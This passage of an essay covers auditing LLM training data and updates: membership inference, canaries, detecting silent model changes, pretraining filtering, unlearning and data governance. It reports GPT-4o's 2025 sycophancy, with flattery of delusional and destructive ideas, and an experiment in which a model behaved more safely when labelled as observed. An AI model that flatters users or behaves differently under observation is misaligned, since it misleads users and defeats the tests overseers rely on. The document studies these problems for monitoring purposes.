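An AUC of 0.7 is of little use for deciding whether a particular document was in the training data. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members will catch only about 6 percent of members. Outsiders also can't train 128 copies of a frontier model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reduces the work by concentrating on the places where the model predicts the wrong token, which reveal more about membership. Its method trains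 no reference model and runs each document through a model only twice, whereas an earlier method needed about 42 runs. But many commercial services return only text, so outsiders can't measure the loss.

Hayes and colleagues also found that repetition makes a document easier to detect. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They found that documents used late in training tend to be easier to detect too, although document length complicates the pattern. A developer that adds a small file at the end of training and repeats it several times is therefore more likely to leave a detectable trace than one that mixes the file into a new web crawl.

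### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper rarely cares about one article. It wants to know whether a company used its archive, and that is an easier question because weak evidence from many articles adds up. *Dataset inference* compares the model's scores on a suspect collection with its scores on similar documents that were definitely not in the corpus. If the two groups are the same size, the strength of the evidence is roughly:

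z ≈ δ × √(n/2)

Here n is the number of documents in each group, and δ is the average gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations of the individual scores. A test with an AUC of 0.55 is almost useless for a single article, and under the same bell-curve assumption its δ is about 0.18. But with 1,000 articles in each group, z is about 4, which is strong evidence because a value that high would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 tries.

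The comparison documents are hard to find. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) requires that they come from the same distribution as the suspect documents and are confirmed to be absent from the training data. A newspaper could try unpublished drafts, but if its published articles are more polished, the test may detect the editing instead of the training. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that even the training and test halves of a public benchmark can differ enough to cause false positives. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a model to write the missing comparison set, which helps only if the synthetic text closely resembles the real text.

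*Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes another method, which works even when a service returns only text. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection and measures how its answers change on the rest. An unusually large shift suggests the model had already trained on the collection. The method works only if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model.

A positive result is evidence that the model was trained on the data, but a negative result is inconclusive. This matters to the owner of the licensed archive that the developer removed in the worked example. If the developer only continued training the old model, a positive result would still be correct, because the model had already learned from the archive. If the developer retrained from scratch, a negative result would be consistent with its claim to have removed the archive but wouldn't prove it.

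### Planting a canary

A publisher can avoid having to find comparison documents by planting canary strings, unique markers that an auditor with access to the corpus could search for directly. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that producers of dangerous data register such strings with a regulator, which would share them privately with developers. Developers would have to scan their data and exclude any document containing one. If a model later reproduced a registered string, the regulator would know that this screening had failed somewhere.

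A publisher could run a more sensitive test:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. Pick one at random, put it on the website, and keep the other 999 secret.
3. After each model update, measure the model's loss on all 1,000.

If the model has never seen the published string, that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The secret strings are ideal for comparison because they came from the same random process and nobody else has them. If the publisher changed the published string every month, it could also learn roughly when the developer collected the publisher's pages.

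Canaries provide limited evidence. A string that appears once in trillions of tokens may leave no measurable trace, so failing to detect it is only weak evidence that the text wasn't used. Someone else may have copied the page, so detecting the string shows that the text reached the corpus but not that the company crawled the publisher's site. A developer could also delete every odd-looking string and keep the articles.

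*LexiMark* (2025) makes the mark harder to remove by substituting words within the text itself. In one experiment, the model had trained on only 35 percent of the marked records, but comparing 50 of them with 50 unused records still gave a statistically significant result. However, a newspaper may not want software to change its wording.

### Has the model changed?

The models behind online services can change without much explanation. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether 1,000 numbers were prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, and its accuracy in counting "happy" numbers fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent. GPT-3.5 got better at both tasks.

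*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the study had measured a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers inferred. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was really checking for divisors. The study had also marked code as a failure if the model put ordinary text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

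Chen and colleagues' later figures, quoted above, come from a set of 500 primes and 500 composites, on which the March version still did much better than the June version. The choice of composites probably explains most of the disagreement. The critics excluded any number with a factor below 30, but about 95 percent of composites in the range have one. The March version may have identified the easy composites correctly and answered "prime" for the rest. The June version usually did not follow the instruction to work step by step, and its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March.

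The objection is right about ability, but a business whose software depended on the March answers would have had trouble either way. The objection also matters for designing monitoring tests. If every question has the same correct answer, a change in how the model guesses can look like a collapse in performance.

### Statistical tests for a changed model

Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Detecting a change is harder when the model's name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that such a change makes an audit out of date, and nothing in the audit's result shows this. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that a company's compliance documents may describe a model that its customers no longer get.

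A tester can't simply ask the same question twice and compare the answers, because models choose their words partly at random. The tester has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do so by lining up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counting the positions where they match:

D = (average match within the old sample) + (average match within the new sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

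If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the tester can shuffle the old and new answers together thousands of times and recalculate D each time.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test caught a median of 77.4 percent of changes at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. These changes were watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the model's output, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had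 released.

Newer tests are far cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, although LoRA fine-tuning is harder to detect because it alters the model much less. They monitored 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes but declined to give details.

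Only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses the lowest randomness setting, at which a model should always choose its most likely next token. For some prompts, two tokens are tied for most likely, and the reply switches between them. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same reply every time.

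B3IT sends five such prompts three times each. One prompt would not be enough because, if two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical replies a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). In a 23-day trial on 53 services, the researchers found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. They confirmed one from the public log of Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different and larger one.

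Other tests identify which model is answering. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from short lists of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about obscure facts, including ones that a model consistently gets wrong. Both teams designed their tests to catch resellers that secretly supply a cheaper model, but a tester could save a model's results and repeat the test after a suspected update.

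| Test | Requests per check | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | 250 | Median of 77.4% of changes caught, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per check |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | 10 | AUC of 0.915 on small changes | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues) | 15 | AUC of 0.9 on small changes | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
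| Choices from lists (Miao and colleagues) | 250 | Over 99.5% correct for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per check |
| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | Not stated | All 155 substitutions caught, no false alarms in 16 controls | About $0.67 per check for GPT-6 Astra |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because swapping a whole model is much easier to detect than one step of fine-tuning. The figures from small trials are also uncertain. With no false alarms in 16 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 percent.

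False alarms add up when a tester checks often. An hourly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year, so the tester needs a much stricter threshold. Log-probability tracking reported a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

These tests can correctly detect a change that has nothing to do with training data. New chips, a different system prompt or a changed default setting can set them off, and Miao and colleagues found that even minor configuration changes did so for some models. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test meant to tolerate differences in how honest companies run the same model, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16 in total. Anyone monitoring training data might do better to accept a sensitive test and ask the developer for its list of changes after each alarm.

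A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* presents a test that makes this harder by avoiding recognisable patterns of requests. However, the tester needs a genuine copy of the model to compare against, so the test can't be used on the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### The flattering GPT-4o

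None of these tests can show whether a change is for the worse. In April 2025, OpenAI knew when it had updated its model and had tested the new version in several ways, but still released it and had to withdraw it within days.

The model was GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded such answers.

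OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes, but the explanation is plausible. A manifest listing the ratings would not have shown how much influence they had gained relative to the older signals.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally showed good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the release process included no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was also a weak check because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings, among other things, to judge such tests, and it had trained the model to earn those ratings.

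Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable numbers than to these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished the next day.
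- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching early use and feedback, the company concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** It published a first explanation, which admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes it.

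By then, the public had noticed too. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when the evidence rested on judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and to describe their known limitations.

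OpenAI made this update in ChatGPT, so an outsider running the statistical tests on a dated version of GPT-4o, which developers can request by name, would probably not have detected it. A monitor therefore has to test the product that the public uses.

### A before-and-after test

A company or regulator could apply these lessons by first running the old and new versions on the same questions, on the same day, with the same settings. If the tester compared today's answers with ones saved months ago, a change in the chips or the system prompt could look like an effect of the new data. Outsiders often have to rely on saved answers because the old version may no longer be available, so they should record its answers in full while they can.

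The questions should include a fixed set, repeated for every update, so that the results can be compared over time. Fixed questions eventually leak onto the web and into training data, so the tester also needs a second set, of the same kind and difficulty, that only the testing team sees. If the new version improves on the fixed set but not on the secret one, its training data probably included the fixed questions.

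Both sets should cover subjects the update was not meant to affect. After the car-maintenance update, for example, the tester could ask for advice about money, health or family quarrels, including some cases where the user proposes something foolish and hopes for approval.

#### How many answers to collect

The number of answers depends on how small a change the tester wants to catch. A standard formula for comparing two rates gives:

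n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old version's rate of bad answers, p₂ is the rate the tester wants to be able to detect, and n is the number of answers needed from each version. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of catching a real change from p₁ to p₂.

| Old rate of bad answers | New rate | Answers needed from each version |
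|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | About 3,820 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | About 235,000 |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so they should come from thousands of different questions. Asking 38 questions 100 times each would give a precise result for those 38 questions but little information about any others. Comparing the two versions question by question usually reduces the number of answers needed.

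Testing many behaviours at once requires more answers. A company that tested 50 behaviours would get two or three false alarms on average, even if nothing had changed. It could cut the false-alarm rate for each test to 0.1 percent, but would then need about 8,300 answers instead of 3,820 to detect a rise from 2 to 3 percent.

#### When to stop or reverse a release

The tester should set the limits before seeing any results, much as in the FDA's predetermined change control plans. "No significant difference" is a poor rule for approving an update, because a company could pass by running a small test. The company should instead have to show that any increase in bad answers is small. For example, it could release the update only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase lies entirely below one percentage point. With 3,820 answers from each version and an old rate of 2 percent, an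 update that left the rate unchanged would pass about 88 percent of the time, and one that raised it by a full point would pass about 2.5 percent.

The company would then release the update in stages, perhaps to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone, while keeping a random group on the old version for comparison. Real use is the only practical way to find problems as rare as those in the last row of the table. Each stage should last longer than a day or two, since OpenAI blamed its mistake partly on ignoring how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The company also has to judge the update by something other than what it trained the model to improve. If it trained on thumbs-up ratings, for example, reviewers could check a sample of conversations for answers that endorsed a bad idea.

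The company needs a threshold for going back at each stage. It could restore the old version automatically if the whole confidence interval for the increase in a serious harm lies above zero, or above one point for a milder harm. Expert testers should also be able to pause a release. If they are uneasy about a model that scores well, the company should find out what bothers them and write a test for it. OpenAI did this for sycophancy only after the release.

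#### Models that recognise a test

A before-and-after test is reliable only if both versions behave in the test as they do in ordinary use. *The name is not the model*, a forum post, reports an experiment that casts doubt on this. When the test conversation was labelled as observed, the model complied with 4 percent of requests, compared with 24 percent under the other condition. The experimenter supplied the label, so this doesn't show that the model could recognise a test unaided. The answers were also noisy, with 36 of 100 decisions changing between runs. Still, a gap this large could badly distort a comparison between versions.

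Suppose that a model gives bad answers 4 percent of the time when it thinks someone is testing it and 24 percent of the time otherwise. If the old version recognises 20 percent of tests, its measured rate is:

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 24% = 20%

If the new version recognises 80 percent of them, its measured rate is:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 24% = 8%

The new version appears much safer, but users still get bad answers 24 percent of the time. A data update alone could cause this mismatch, for instance if the new web text included many published tests and discussions of them.

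Collecting more answers doesn't help, because every answer has the same error. The tester can make it harder for the model to recognise a test by using real requests, with the users' permission, instead of polished test questions. Running each question with and without a label such as "this is a test" shows how much the model's behaviour depends on being watched. If the difference between the labelled and unlabelled answers grows after an update, the company should trust its test scores less and rely more on what it sees during the staged release.

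## Acting on what monitoring finds

A finding about training data affects a model only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and acting gets harder as training goes on. Before pre-training, an engineer can delete a hazardous file in minutes. Once a model has learned from the file, the developer has to retrain the model, try to suppress what it learned, or add safeguards. Governments don't control the training run, but they can require filtering, restrict who gets certain data, pay for data that nobody else will collect, and order companies to delete data or models.

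### Removing hazardous material before training

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer can't recall them, and with a little fine-tuning, users can stop them from refusing dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model would be safer if dangerous material were left out of its training data.

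Researchers filtered out text on subjects related to biological weapons, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. A program first searched every document for technical terms taken from 24,453 biology papers. About 92 percent of the pre-training documents passed this check, and a small classifier was used to select which of the rest to discard. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

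A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that failed the first check, which removed 8.4 percent of the pre-training documents. Most of these were probably harmless. When the team set the classifier to discard only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, it removed 0.9 percent.

With the strict filter, the model's score on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subjects fell from 43.0 to 35.4 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. On a harder version, in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers, its score fell from 36.3 to 24.4 percent. Its average on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 56.1 to 55.5 percent. With the two-stage filter, the average rose to 57.4 percent, so these small differences may be mostly noise.

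O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, while earlier safeguards added after pre-training had failed within a few hundred steps. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the models' original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse such filtering for less than $100 of computing.

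The dataset may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used papers and test questions that are fairly harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge, and they point out that even these cost their creators over $200,000 to prepare. Filtering therefore probably does more to stop an amateur than to stop a well-funded group with its own biologists.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given. The filtered models did well on the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This weakens the case for relying on filtering in AI agents that search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the passage too.

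#### Results from laboratories

Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on harmless tests. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, while the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42 percent of that advantage on the multiple-choice test.

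The Anthropic team also found that a classifier's test results can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, separated harmful from harmless synthetic documents better than their other classifiers. But when they added it as a second check on real pre-training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filtering at all. A regulator should therefore ask for more than a filter's accuracy. Comparing two small models, one trained with the filter and one without, would give much better evidence that it works.

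In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual words from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computation. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, though 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

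Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, found a similar trend in models that predict the structure and behaviour of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, with larger models losing more, but performed about the same on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance and cost about $80 at most.

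The average also hid large differences between viruses. At predicting the effects of mutations, the models were clearly worse only on the family that includes HIV. Their performance on the influenza family hardly changed. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had removed all viral proteins and that its model had become worse at virology, without having protected against the virus a regulator was worried about. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why releasing weights is safe.

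Filtering also keeps the knowledge from legitimate researchers. Training a separate model for each group of users would solve this but would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, in which a single model has a small removable module for each sensitive subject. Text about virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The developer can then switch the module off for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory.

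In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering, and one training run produced five versions with a fifth of the compute. The method also did much better than filtering when only some of the sensitive text was labeled, as is likely in a real corpus. However, Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

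#### What developers disclose

It is hard to tell how much commercial developers filter their training data. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pre-training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies could "absolutely" filter data this way but were "incredibly secretive" about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results.

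Some developers have barely started acting on what monitoring finds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from the pre-training data, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

### Limiting access to hazardous biological data

Since a filtered model is only as safe as the missing data is hard to find, some researchers want to control the data itself. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a dataset could teach a model:

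| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause animal pandemics |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect humans |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known strains |

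Controls would be stricter at higher levels. Data providers could verify users, log each access and watch for unusual downloads. For the most sensitive data, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system where they run their own code and can take out only results that have been checked. If they trained a model there on high-hazard data, they couldn't take out the weights. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to English health records this way, but existing systems like it don't handle large AI training runs.

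Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the plan, estimates in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that it would restrict about 1 percent of biological data. A related paper in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, calls on governments and research funders to impose such limits on a narrow set of pathogen data.

Jaime Yassif of the security non-profit NTI acknowledges that whether a narrow set is enough is an open question. The levels are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves are especially useful for teaching a model dangerous skills. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will spread or survive. If that approach improves, restricting the measurements would achieve much less.

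The proposal also covers only newly created data. Maiwald and colleagues took their viral proteins from a public database, and no access rule could recall the existing copies.

Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the plan. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exception is sensible, but officials would have to recognise the outbreak quickly and could not effectively restrict the data again afterwards.

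Other proposals would apply similar controls at later stages. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiered access to the models, with checks on who the users are and whether they have a legitimate purpose. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats data governance as one part of prevention, alongside oversight of biological AI tools and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These later controls would still help if someone trained a model on data that was no longer controlled.

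### Adding what is missing

Monitoring can also show that a corpus has too little of some kinds of data. Companies have little commercial reason to collect text in a language with few speakers, so governments sometimes pay for it. India's Bhashini programme, for example, funds language data and translation tools for the country's 22 officially recognised languages.

The National Library of Norway and its partners trained Norwegian models with and without material controlled by publishers for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024). Adding books and newspapers tended to improve performance across a range of tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse. A government could use results like these to decide which archives to license and how much to pay. The fiction result also suggests testing a collection before spending heavily on it, though results depend on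 the tasks tested, and fiction might improve performance on storytelling.

The best-known case involving an under-served group began with Gender Shades, an audit of face-analysis systems that found Microsoft's system misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women 20.8 percent of the time. Microsoft then expanded its training data and revised the classifier. A 2019 follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found an error rate of 1.5 percent. Because Microsoft made both changes together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the data. The case does show that publishing a measurement can push a company to fix a gap without an order from a regulator.

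Funders first need to know where the gaps are, which is hard when so few developers disclose their mix of languages.

#### Examples of good conduct

Developers can also add text meant to improve a model's behaviour. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) combined filtering with rewritten versions of unsafe text and examples of refusing harmful requests. Attempts to make the resulting models misbehave succeeded about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent for ordinary models.

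In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened this effect but didn't eliminate it. According to a forum post, *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, Anthropic now trains its models on documents that show an AI assistant doing the right thing in morally difficult situations.

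These improvements may be easier to undo than missing knowledge is to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They also cite research in which some exposure to toxic text made a model easier to steer away from toxicity. Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to help with a weapon, but it can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

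A developer worried about weapons should look first at what training data to remove, while one worried about flattery or deceit should probably look at what to add. A company that adds documents also needs to test the model in situations unlike those the documents describe. Otherwise it may be measuring only how well the model recognises a familiar kind of moral dilemma.

### Correcting after the fact

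#### Orders to delete data and models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to destroy models as well as the data used to develop them. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, which had used customers' pictures from its photo app to develop face recognition. The FTC said that Everalbum had misled people about when it applied face recognition and had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and any models it had developed with users' pictures.

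WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement for the face recognition used in its shops, and a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

These orders remove the benefit of collecting data unlawfully, which a fine may not do. They suit single-purpose models with a clear link to the data. Destroying a general-purpose model because of a few unlawful files among trillions of tokens would cost the developer far more and harm customers who had no part in the offence. A regulator might reasonably hesitate to do that, and a developer that expected this hesitation would have less reason to fear an order.

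Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors, by contrast, did not require the company to destroy any model. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its copies of books downloaded from two pirate libraries. The case is only a partial comparison, because the judge had earlier ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

Any such order works only if the company has linked its manifests to its training runs, including the runs for smaller models, such as classifiers, used to select other training data.

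#### Withdrawing a dataset

LAION-5B was a public list of links to more than 5 billion captioned images, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it within days.

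LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. That is about one link in 2.5 million, far too few for a random sample to find. Thiel had found the material largely by comparing images with fingerprints of known abuse images.

Withdrawing the list did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. LAION suggested that they compare their copies with the new version and delete whatever was missing from it, but it could not make them do so. Models trained on the old data also stayed in use. Runway did not remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until August 2024, and other copies remained available.

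#### Unlearning

Developers would prefer to keep a trained model and remove only what it shouldn't have learned. They can try to do this with *machine unlearning*, which adjusts the model's weights. In one common approach, the developer trains the model to do badly on text about the unwanted subject while preserving its performance on everything else.

A model can retain dangerous knowledge that no longer appears in its answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. At first this worked about as well as filtering the training data. The protection quickly failed after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same fine-tuning. A company could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

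Combining data filtering with circuit breaking did better than either method alone in several tests. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model trained on filtered data to use dangerous information from a prompt. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant passage.

Deleting a fact for privacy or copyright reasons is also difficult. In Sindlinger and colleagues' deletion experiment, even retraining without the source didn't reliably remove a fact, so adjusting the existing model's weights is unlikely to do so.

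A regulator that accepts unlearning as a remedy should at least ask the developer to fine-tune the corrected model briefly on related text and test it again. If the knowledge returns after a few hundred training steps, the unlearning only hid it. Retraining from a clean corpus remains the safer remedy for hazardous knowledge, and its cost is a good reason to check the data before training.

### Who decides what counts as beneficial

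Each of these actions depends on a judgement, at present usually the developer's, about what a model should know and how it should behave. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, discarded documents that scored above a cut-off on their classifier, and could choose how much ordinary chemistry and biology to risk losing for a safer model. Nobody outside the company had a say in that choice, though reasonable people might have chosen a different balance.

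#### The case for public bodies

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that developers shouldn't set their own limits on risk. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Singhal compares this with AI companies' published safety frameworks, in which the companies set the thresholds and judge whether they have met them. Laws that only require companies to publish and follow these frameworks still let the companies do both.

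The argument applies strongly to data, because the people affected by a filter may never learn that it exists. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined the filter used to create C4, a collection of web text. The developers presumably wanted only to keep out pornography and abuse, and the filter discarded any page that contained a word from a list of supposedly offensive terms. It removed about 42 percent of documents in African American English and 6 percent of those in white-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

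A public body could require a check for such effects before a company uses a filter. It could also weigh harms to people who aren't the company's customers. Hausenloy and colleagues would make filtering mandatory but don't propose a universal definition of harmful content. They want developers to report their decisions so the public can challenge them.

#### The case against

A government that can make companies remove dangerous training data can use the same power against data it finds inconvenient. China's rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and its national standard for training data covers political content as well as breaches of privacy. Providers therefore use the same process to protect personal information and screen out criticism of the government.

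In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. This demand for neutrality carries a political view, since the order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. The order is much narrower than China's rules because it covers only government purchases, and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But developers may not want to maintain a separate model for the government, so the order can also affect the models the public gets.

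The technical results make this worry more serious. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built is not specific to biology. An official could replace the 24,453 papers with articles about a banned religious movement and run the same program using less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training. If the researchers' explanation is right, filtering would work best on precise facts found in few documents, such as details of a little-known massacre. It would work less well on general attitudes or on events that much of the web discusses.

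Leaving everything to companies doesn't remove the political risk, because a government can pressure a handful of companies in private. People can at least contest published rules in court or at an election, where these are free.

#### Narrow harms or public deliberation

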